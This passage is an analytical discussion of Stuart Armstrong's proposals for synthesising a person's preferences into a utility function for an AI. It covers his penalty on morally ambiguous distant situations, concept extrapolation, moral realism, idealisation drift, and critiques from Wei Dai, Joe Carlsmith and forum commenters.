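Armstrong's main default is a penalty on situations where familiar moral concepts no longer clearly apply. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), he considers a race of people who want to be slaves. When people condemn slavery, they have in mind its usual features, such as coercion and suffering, and the condemnation becomes less clear if some of these are missing. People would still be sure they did not want to be slaves themselves, but they might not know what they wanted for the willing slaves. Armstrong sees no point in freeing the willing slaves. He finds it much harder to say whether anyone should change them to want freedom, or whether it would matter if this was done by manipulation rather than force.

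Armstrong would rather not create beings that want to be enslaved or eaten. He prefers non-conscious robots to conscious willing slaves, and vat-grown meat to Douglas Adams's talking animal that invites diners to eat it. He therefore proposes that when the ideas behind a strong preference no longer go together in some situation, the AI should initially treat that situation as bad and worth avoiding.

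The synthesis already gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, however certain the person feels, but low weights only make the AI nearly indifferent to those situations. It might then bring about a world of willing slaves for a trivial gain elsewhere. A penalty gives it a reason not to.

The penalty depends on moral distance, not on how advanced the technology is. Armstrong considers ancient China more distant from us than *Star Wars*, and he describes a future with spaceships and present-day morality as "today's world—with lasers!" He is more wary of a future in which computers run imperfect copies of people's minds. In *Models of preferences in distant situations*, he says human flourishing might have disappeared entirely in such a future, so it may be best to avoid it without working out whether human preferences still apply there.

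A person's other preferences can override the penalty. Armstrong says that the standard ideas about sexuality have already fragmented and that those about gender are doing so. Someone might have had a meta-preference for respecting the conclusions people reach about these matters after reflection, and those people might be happy with the new situation. Armstrong has similar meta-preferences about some future changes to the human condition that would worry him at first but that he thinks he would accept on reflection.

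If the person has no such preference, the penalty still applies, even though they may never have wanted it. Armstrong concedes that this overrides the person "to some extent". He classifies the penalty as a global meta-preference.

The agenda describes the penalty as slight, so it should rarely outweigh a strong conviction. But it also won't outweigh the AI's conclusion that some strange world would be magnificent, even if the AI reached that conclusion by extrapolating badly.

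### Is the penalty just a bias towards the status quo?

Armstrong accepts that his default adds a status quo bias, but thinks prudence justifies it when one is defining values. One reader tested this by reversing the question. If everyone in some world were happier than people are now, but nobody there could conceive of liberty or prestige, should someone change them so that they valued liberty? The reader found such cases ambiguous and agreed that some status quo bias was justified, but worried that it might rule out any change that left someone worse off. Armstrong replied that he wants to lock in people's current values, not their current circumstances. An AI acting on those values can still accept losses in one area for larger gains in another.

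Another reader compared the willing slaves to someone whom a wizard has brainwashed into wanting slavery. Most people would restore the victim's desire for freedom, and the reader asked why they shouldn't do the same for the slaves. Armstrong replied that restoring it partly satisfies the preferences the victim used to have about their future self. The reader answered that people also have preferences about their descendants and other sentient beings, and asked why these deserve less respect. Armstrong's default does use people's preferences about other beings when deciding whether to create a willing slave race. It is harder to decide how much those preferences should count once the slaves exist and have preferences of their own.

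A third reader thought the penalty was "more of a theorem than an axiom", because it follows from caution about overestimates. For example, an AI might have to choose between a familiar future worth 8 and a hundred unfamiliar futures worth 5 each. It estimates the familiar one accurately, but its estimates of the others can be up to 10 too high or too low. At least one of the hundred will probably look worth nearly 15, and the AI will choose it and get 5. If it underestimates an unfamiliar future, it only misses an opportunity, so it should guess low when in doubt. The reader added that no separate penalty would be needed if the AI kept track of the full range of possible values. Armstrong said he would consider this, and when someone asked four years later whether he agreed, he said he believed he did.

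The argument works well when the AI is unsure what a person's preferences imply, but less well when those preferences imply nothing definite. If a person's concept of slavery does not settle how bad willing slavery is, there is no true value for the AI to overestimate, and tracking probabilities won't supply one. The designers still have to decide how to treat such cases, and Armstrong's penalty is one way to do so.

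### Present or future preferences

The designers also need a default for people whose preferences will change. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong adds a second robot that sorts objects in the same room. Before work starts, the first robot says it doesn't care which of them puts an object in the right bin. Halfway through, it wants to have achieved at least as much as the other robot, and until it catches up, it gives priority to its own successes. If the robot has no meta-preference about this, the designers must choose between its present preferences and its expected future ones. If it has a strong meta-preference for the future ones, the AI follows those, even if the robot wrongly believes its preferences won't change.

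Armstrong's example of imagined poverty, in *Models of preferences in distant situations*, raises the same choice for a human. Someone says that if they were poor they would save rather than spend, but in fact they would spend. They now want to save in that situation, and the preference for spending is one they don't have and may never have. Armstrong does not choose between the two, because he expects a good synthesis to reach an acceptable outcome either way. He rejects only a third answer, that they would ask their personal accountant for advice, because someone who gives it is mistaken about what being poor is like.

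Armstrong's default changed between 2018 and 2019. The 2018 method gives each value the weight it is likely to have in the future, averaged over futures in which the AI does not unduly influence the person's development. In his example, a person is currently committed to losing weight, but the AI predicts that dieting will be unpleasant and that the person will soon give up and learn to accept their weaknesses, so it gives slimness a low weight. The 2019 agenda relies on how the person would answer short questions now, so the commitment would count much more.

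Armstrong allows for averaging over a period, but a short period gives too much influence to momentary urges and a long one leaves more room for manipulation or drift. The default could determine whether the AI helps the dieter at all. Both results meet Armstrong's standard of avoiding disaster, but the dieter might reasonably care a great deal which one they get.

### From avoiding the unfamiliar to understanding it

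An AI can avoid unfamiliar situations only when it has a familiar alternative. In the toy model, purple cubes and purple eggs begin to arrive among the red rubes and blue bleggs. Armstrong gives three ways to extend the robot's preferences. The robot could ignore the purple objects, though it would need a sharp boundary between a slightly purple rube and a slightly red purple cube. It could treat each object as a rube or blegg to the degree that it resembles one. Or it could use two spare bins for the purple objects and sort everything along a scale. He says the best choice depends on how machine learning extends concepts, on the designers' defaults or on the robot's meta-preferences.

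Armstrong's later work on model splintering took up this problem and led to "concept extrapolation", which the AXRP interview describes as sensibly extending a concept to new situations. For example, physicists had to extend the concept of mass when they learned about special relativity, and an AI that recognises hot dogs may have to classify a new combination of sausage and bread. If an AI could do this reliably for moral concepts, it would need the 2019 penalty less often.

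The interview also covers the possibility that a concept has more than one sensible extension. In the toy model, a purple icosahedron, a fairly round solid with twenty flat faces, arrives on the belt. Its colour is exactly halfway between red and blue, so the robot relies on its next strongest association, that rubes have sharp edges, and treats the object as closer to a rube. Armstrong notes that another robot might see it as closer to a blegg. Slavery could divide people in the same way. Someone who associates it mainly with coercion might not count the willing slaves as slaves, while someone who associates it mainly with servitude would. If one person makes both associations equally strongly, the AI again needs a meta-preference or a default to choose between them.

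## Moral realism and which values to endorse

A moral realist would object to letting a meta-preference or a default decide the case of the willing slaves. Moral realism holds that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's preferences. If it is true, creating a race that wants to be enslaved is either wrong or not wrong, and a synthesis that gives the incorrect answer is mistaken. Armstrong is not a realist, and under his scheme a synthesis cannot be mistaken in this way.

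### Constructing values

Armstrong says in the agenda that the AI constructs U_H rather than discovers it, and his reason is practical. Some realist theories hold that a correct U_H exists, usually a unique one, but none of them provides an effective method for finding it. He thinks that treating the task as discovery without such a method would be highly dangerous. An AI instructed to find the true values, with no test for having found them, would still have to stop somewhere, and it might settle on a tidy theory that leaves out most of what people care about.

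Only the step of combining partial preferences is construction in this sense. Partial preferences are facts about people's mental models, so the AI can be wrong about them, but those facts don't determine a single way to combine them. One commenter on the agenda concluded that once the designers have specified a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. The commenter found this liberating, but saw a public relations problem in telling people that they have no actual preferences. Armstrong suggested saying instead that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, so the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. That is easier to accept, though the word "approximation" partly implies that there is a right answer.

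### How far realists and anti-realists agree

Armstrong also claims that realism and anti-realism start out almost identical in practice once meta-preferences are taken into account. Realists often have in mind examples of what would show that realism doesn't work, and anti-realists still want to simplify and organise their moral intuitions.

A moral realist and an anti-realist might both think cruelty to animals is wrong, eat meat and feel uneasy about it. The realist suspects that one of these attitudes conflicts with the moral truth, while the anti-realist doesn't believe in such a truth but dislikes having attitudes that clash. If someone asks them a short question about it, both will say they want a principle that covers the case, and both will reject any principle that approves of torture. The AI would record much the same preferences and meta-preferences for each, so it would give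 them a similar U_H. Armstrong's claim therefore seems right for people with moderate views.

It is less convincing for people with strong theoretical commitments, such as a realist who wants only total wellbeing to count. A commenter on *A theory of human values* pointed out that some people believe their actions matter infinitely more if realism is true, which amounts to an overriding meta-preference to act as though it is. The commenter added that if realism is false, an AI that tried to satisfy this meta-preference could act in all kinds of ways.

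Realists and anti-realists also disagree about what it would mean if different minds came to share the same values. *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* begins with the possibility that most intelligent beings have similar preferences because there are facts about which preferences one should have, and species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them. A realist of this kind would treat agreement between very different minds as evidence of truth, much as scientists treat agreement between independent measurements. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong instead says that if minds with very different preferences all end up with similar ones, the process has lost much of the information it started with. Information about people's meta-preferences can't settle this, because the disagreement is over whether those preferences are evidence of something else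 or are themselves what matters.

### Wrong preferences and evil ones

The synthesis corrects preferences that rest on false beliefs. For example, someone might want to date a particular person because they expect the relationship to make them happy and respected. The AI records the wishes for happiness and respect, and steers them away from the relationship if it would bring neither. The AI would also drop a preference that depends on trees being able to think, or make it conditional on that being true. The synthesis also accounts for people's mistaken predictions about themselves, such as expecting lasting satisfaction from achieving a goal.

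Armstrong's synthesis does not correct bad values, so a selfish or bigoted person gets a selfish or bigoted U_H. In the agenda's terms, U_H will reflect the ways a person is evil but not the ways they are wrong.

Preferences are often mixed with factual beliefs. Someone may want to keep foreigners out of their town because they falsely believe that foreigners commit most of the crime there. The AI can correct this preference if the person would stop minding once they knew the truth, but not if they would still object. In many cases, it would have to estimate how much of the hostility depended on the belief.

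The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whose values seem to be in error, and only one is a straightforward mistake of fact. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the "puppy" is a simple robot that feels nothing. Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Armstrong's scheme would correct Alfred's preference automatically, but it would weaken or remove Harriet's desire only because she disapproves of it. If she were content with her sadism, the scheme would give that desire full weight.

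Moral realists would distinguish beliefs from values differently than Armstrong does. If it is false that foreigners matter less than other people, a bigot who thinks they do is mistaken in the same way as someone who believes that trees can think, and a procedure that corrects false beliefs should correct both. Armstrong's rule could stay the same, provided the AI could tell which moral beliefs were false.

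*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects on different grounds. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, does not specify which preferences are acceptable, so a bigot's U_H can be coherent. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that all stakeholders would negotiate. An assistant following such standards could refuse to help with persecution even if its user wanted it to.

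Armstrong would deal with the problem later, when combining different people's utility functions. He suggests first removing anti-altruistic preferences, meaning desires for others to come to harm. He admits in the Future of Life Institute interview that the boundary is unclear. Wanting an opponent to lose to one's brilliant chess strategy is fine, and wanting someone to be lowered slowly into boiling acid is not, but enjoyment of other people's defeats comes in many degrees. Until someone takes this step, an AI that serves one person's U_H protects others only as far as that person cares about them.

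### Staying close to the starting point

Consistency and philosophical reflection also count only as far as the person cares about them. Armstrong expects philosophers, and anyone willing to accept a theory's uncomfortable conclusions, to get a more idealised U_H than most people because they have strong meta-preferences for idealisation.

Reflective equilibrium, where preferences and meta-preferences all agree, requires more than this of everyone. So does coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. CEV applies to humanity as a whole and allows that humanity may want nothing coherent, whereas Armstrong's procedure applies to one person and has to produce an answer.

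Armstrong objects that reflective equilibrium is too easy to reach and that it is only a local test. A set of values passes if a person who holds it would endorse it, however far it is from the values that person started with. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he illustrates this with an imaginary version of himself, Mahatma Armstrong, who wants to become more compassionate. Each new version extends its compassion further and wants its successor to go further still. Eventually he values insects, and then rocks, as much as humans, and finally he gets rid of humans because they can damage mountains.

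Armstrong sees nothing wrong with wanting to be an idealised version of oneself. Repeating the step is dangerous, because an ideal self's ideal self may have little in common with the original. He suggests that later versions should also satisfy the original's idea of what is good. In the example, this would mean using the original Armstrong's understanding of compassion.

Carlsmith describes a similar problem for theories that tie a person's values to what an idealised version of them would value. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which are probably not conscious. It tells him that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being understands something precious or has gone wrong.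 He concludes that imagined selves have only the authority a person chooses to give them.

Armstrong treats CEV in much the same way. If someone wishes their preferences were more like the ones CEV would produce, that wish counts as a meta-preference. Otherwise, CEV's conclusions do not directly influence U_H, because they come from situations so unlike ordinary life.

In the interview, Lucas Perry asked whether this was just a bias towards a person's current self. Armstrong replied that the designers have to start from some set of preferences, and that future preferences could be almost anything. With enough pressure, he said, one future Stuart is a Nazi, and others are saints. He would accept an average of his present preferences and his reasonable future ones, but which ones count as reasonable depends at least partly on what he values now.

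This is a good argument against unlimited drift, but how far values move from their starting point does not show whether they have been corrupted or improved. Someone from a bigoted community might give up their bigotry after a year among the people they had despised. Many would call that moral growth, but the synthesis would not include that change in advance unless the person already had some wish to be less prejudiced.

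Even a fixed starting point may not give a single answer. A commenter on one of Armstrong's posts about agents made of smaller agents compared a person to a corporation. An AI could watch what the corporation does, ask it through an official channel, learn what its employees want, or ask how it would like conflicts among these to be settled. The commenter thought that the last approach, applied to a human, could lead to several stable results. Some questions might persuade a person to value explicit reasoning most, while others might persuade the same person to favor universal love, joy and the parts of the mind that do not reason explicitly. Either set of preferences would agree with the meta-preferences the person expressed.

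Armstrong replied that this was almost certainly true, and is why he wants to preserve all meta-preferences to some degree. Doing so prevents a questioner from eliminating one side completely. But the AI still has to decide how many questions of each kind to include, which could affect how much weight each side gets.

### Does consistency deserve special standing?

People on the forum LessWrong later argued about whether idealised preferences have any special authority. The person who started the dispute objected to defining the good as whatever an idealised self would approve of. On their view, the definition is circular if the idealisation includes moral knowledge, and if it includes only facts and good reasoning, it doesn't explain why anyone ought to care about the result.

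A commenter who mostly agreed applied this to consistency. Most people say that their moral preferences should be consistent, but most also say that it would be immoral for someone to torture their family, and they probably wouldn't call that less important than consistency. Saying that they would appreciate consistency if they thought for longer doesn't help, because it assumes that longer thought has special authority. The commenter cited Armstrong, Carlsmith and the writer Scott Alexander as people who deny that consistency always takes priority. Alexander would rather change his axioms than accept a horrifying conclusion, and if every set of axioms leads to something terrible when extended to infinity, he will refuse to extend them that far.

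A defender of CEV answered that people need only take the steps towards consistency that they endorse, beginning with safe ones such as getting enough sleep. They could also keep a copy of their original self with veto power. This resembles Armstrong's idea of tying later selves to the first. However, the defender expected people to end up extremely far from where they began, and Armstrong would see that distance as a risk. The commenter accepted the procedure as a practical plan but denied that its result would be uniquely right.

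Armstrong's scheme is mostly consistent with the commenter's view, because it treats a wish for consistency as one meta-preference among others. But it also turns everyone's preferences into a utility function, including those of people who don't care about consistency. Fitting a utility function can be quite a weak requirement. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong notes that a strict rule-follower's morality fits a function that equals 1 if the person obeys every rule and 0 if they break any.

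Carlsmith has also asked why anti-realists should try to systematise their ethics rather than do whatever seems right in each case. He is dissatisfied with two common answers, a basic preference for consistency and the risk of losing money by trading in circles. Armstrong relies on something like both. His scheme measures the preference for consistency as a meta-preference, and the risk of trading in circles is close to his reason for wanting a utility function. His dessert example suggests that this risk is small for people. His case is better for an AI that can modify itself, because inconsistent goals might change in ways nobody chose.

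### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on *A theory of human values*, Wei Dai objected that the scheme assumes anti-realism. Suppose total hedonic utilitarianism is the true moral theory, so only the total balance of pleasure over pain matters. Wei Dai would consider it terrible if the synthesis devoted only a small fraction of the universe's resources to improving that balance. Under this theory, value grows roughly in proportion to the resources used to create it. If 10% were used this way and the rest produced nothing of value under the theory, the result would be as bad as a 90% chance of losing everything.

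Armstrong replied that he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular view of morality, but the more he worked on the subject, the less coherent realism seemed to him. His attitude to most realist arguments was "define your terms and start proving your claims". If strong evidence for realism appeared, designers could build it into the synthesis, or tell people about it and let it influence their preferences. He was also willing to add some realist assumptions now, since he thought this would only make a small shift among adequate outcomes.

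This helps only if the evidence arrives before an AI starts acting on a fixed U_H. Armstrong's standard of adequacy also depends on what people prefer now. He argues that most people are more afraid of losing something valuable altogether than of falling far short of the best possible future. He writes that people may say they believe in total utilitarianism, but they don't feel that a trillion cubed people is a trillion times better than a trillion squared. Wei Dai did not share this attitude, and Armstrong replied that Wei Dai might not be typical. Even if that is so, typical people's feelings do not determine how much value the future loses if realism is true.

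Armstrong also expected the synthesis to reflect the first possibility in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* if it were true. This seems doubtful, because a few short questions are unlikely to reveal the moral facts that a species learns on the way to an intergalactic civilisation. Someone might have a meta-preference for following the moral truth, whatever it is, but the scheme accepts conditional meta-preferences only when a short stream of information can meet the condition. An AI that already knew the moral facts might treat them like any other facts, but the scheme does not require it to look for them.

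Wei Dai next objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences, though Wei Dai would worry less if the AI used those of the philosopher William MacAskill. Others have meta-preferences that lead to different values, which can't all be right if moral realism is true. Wei Dai therefore called for "metaphilosophical paternalism". Metaphilosophy is the study of how philosophy works and how to do it well, and the paternalism would mean not simply relying on each person's own standards for reasoning about values.

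Armstrong's plan to give ordinary preferences more weight in such cases doesn't make those preferences correct. When addressing disagreements between people, he replied that realism is poorly defined. Some versions allow different moral facts for humans and AIs, so there might be different ones for different humans too. The only version he found coherent bases morality on acausal trade, a form of cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can predict one another. Even that version would require synthesising each individual's preferences first. This is a reasonable answer to some realists, but not to one who thinks total hedonic utilitarianism is true for everybody.

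Wei Dai also feared that competition to build AI would lock in people's values too early. Wei Dai saw a small hope that someone would first find an approach to metaphilosophy that most philosophically sophisticated people could see was right, as happened with the methods of mathematics and science. Otherwise, countries and companies would probably need to coordinate to prevent the lock-in. Another commenter wondered whether people would know when they had found the right approach, and pointed out that at some point they would have to hand control to a procedure chosen in advance.

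Armstrong looks for kinds of moral growth that could continue once people's values are stable. For example, someone might want to be an anarchist if anarchism turns out to produce the greatest human flourishing, so learning facts could change their politics. Combining everyone's preferences could also produce moral progress without changing any individual's values. He considers a slider that gradually makes people less selfish, but thinks it feels like a cheat because they would already know where they would end up. More open-ended change would make people less efficient at getting what they currently value, and he doesn't settle how to preserve that kind of change. None of this resolves Wei Dai's worry that the values the AI locks in might be mistaken.

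Wei Dai asked whether the AI would have to learn philosophy. MacAskill works out his values by doing philosophy, so extracting his meta-preferences correctly seems to require learning how he does it. Armstrong replied that an AI could run a simulation of MacAskill until the simulated MacAskill thought he had found a good metaphilosophy, or look for a description of one that MacAskill would accept. But Armstrong expected his own system to produce something less satisfying. MacAskill would see roughly why the AI had built it, but would find parts ad hoc and wish it fitted together better.

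Armstrong considers that result adequate. Accepting it avoids the difficulty of teaching an AI to do philosophy, but largely concedes Wei Dai's point. The AI would capture MacAskill's opinions about how to reason at one moment without learning to improve them as he does. If MacAskill's strongest meta-preference is to keep questioning his values, he could fairly complain that the synthesis has not respected it.
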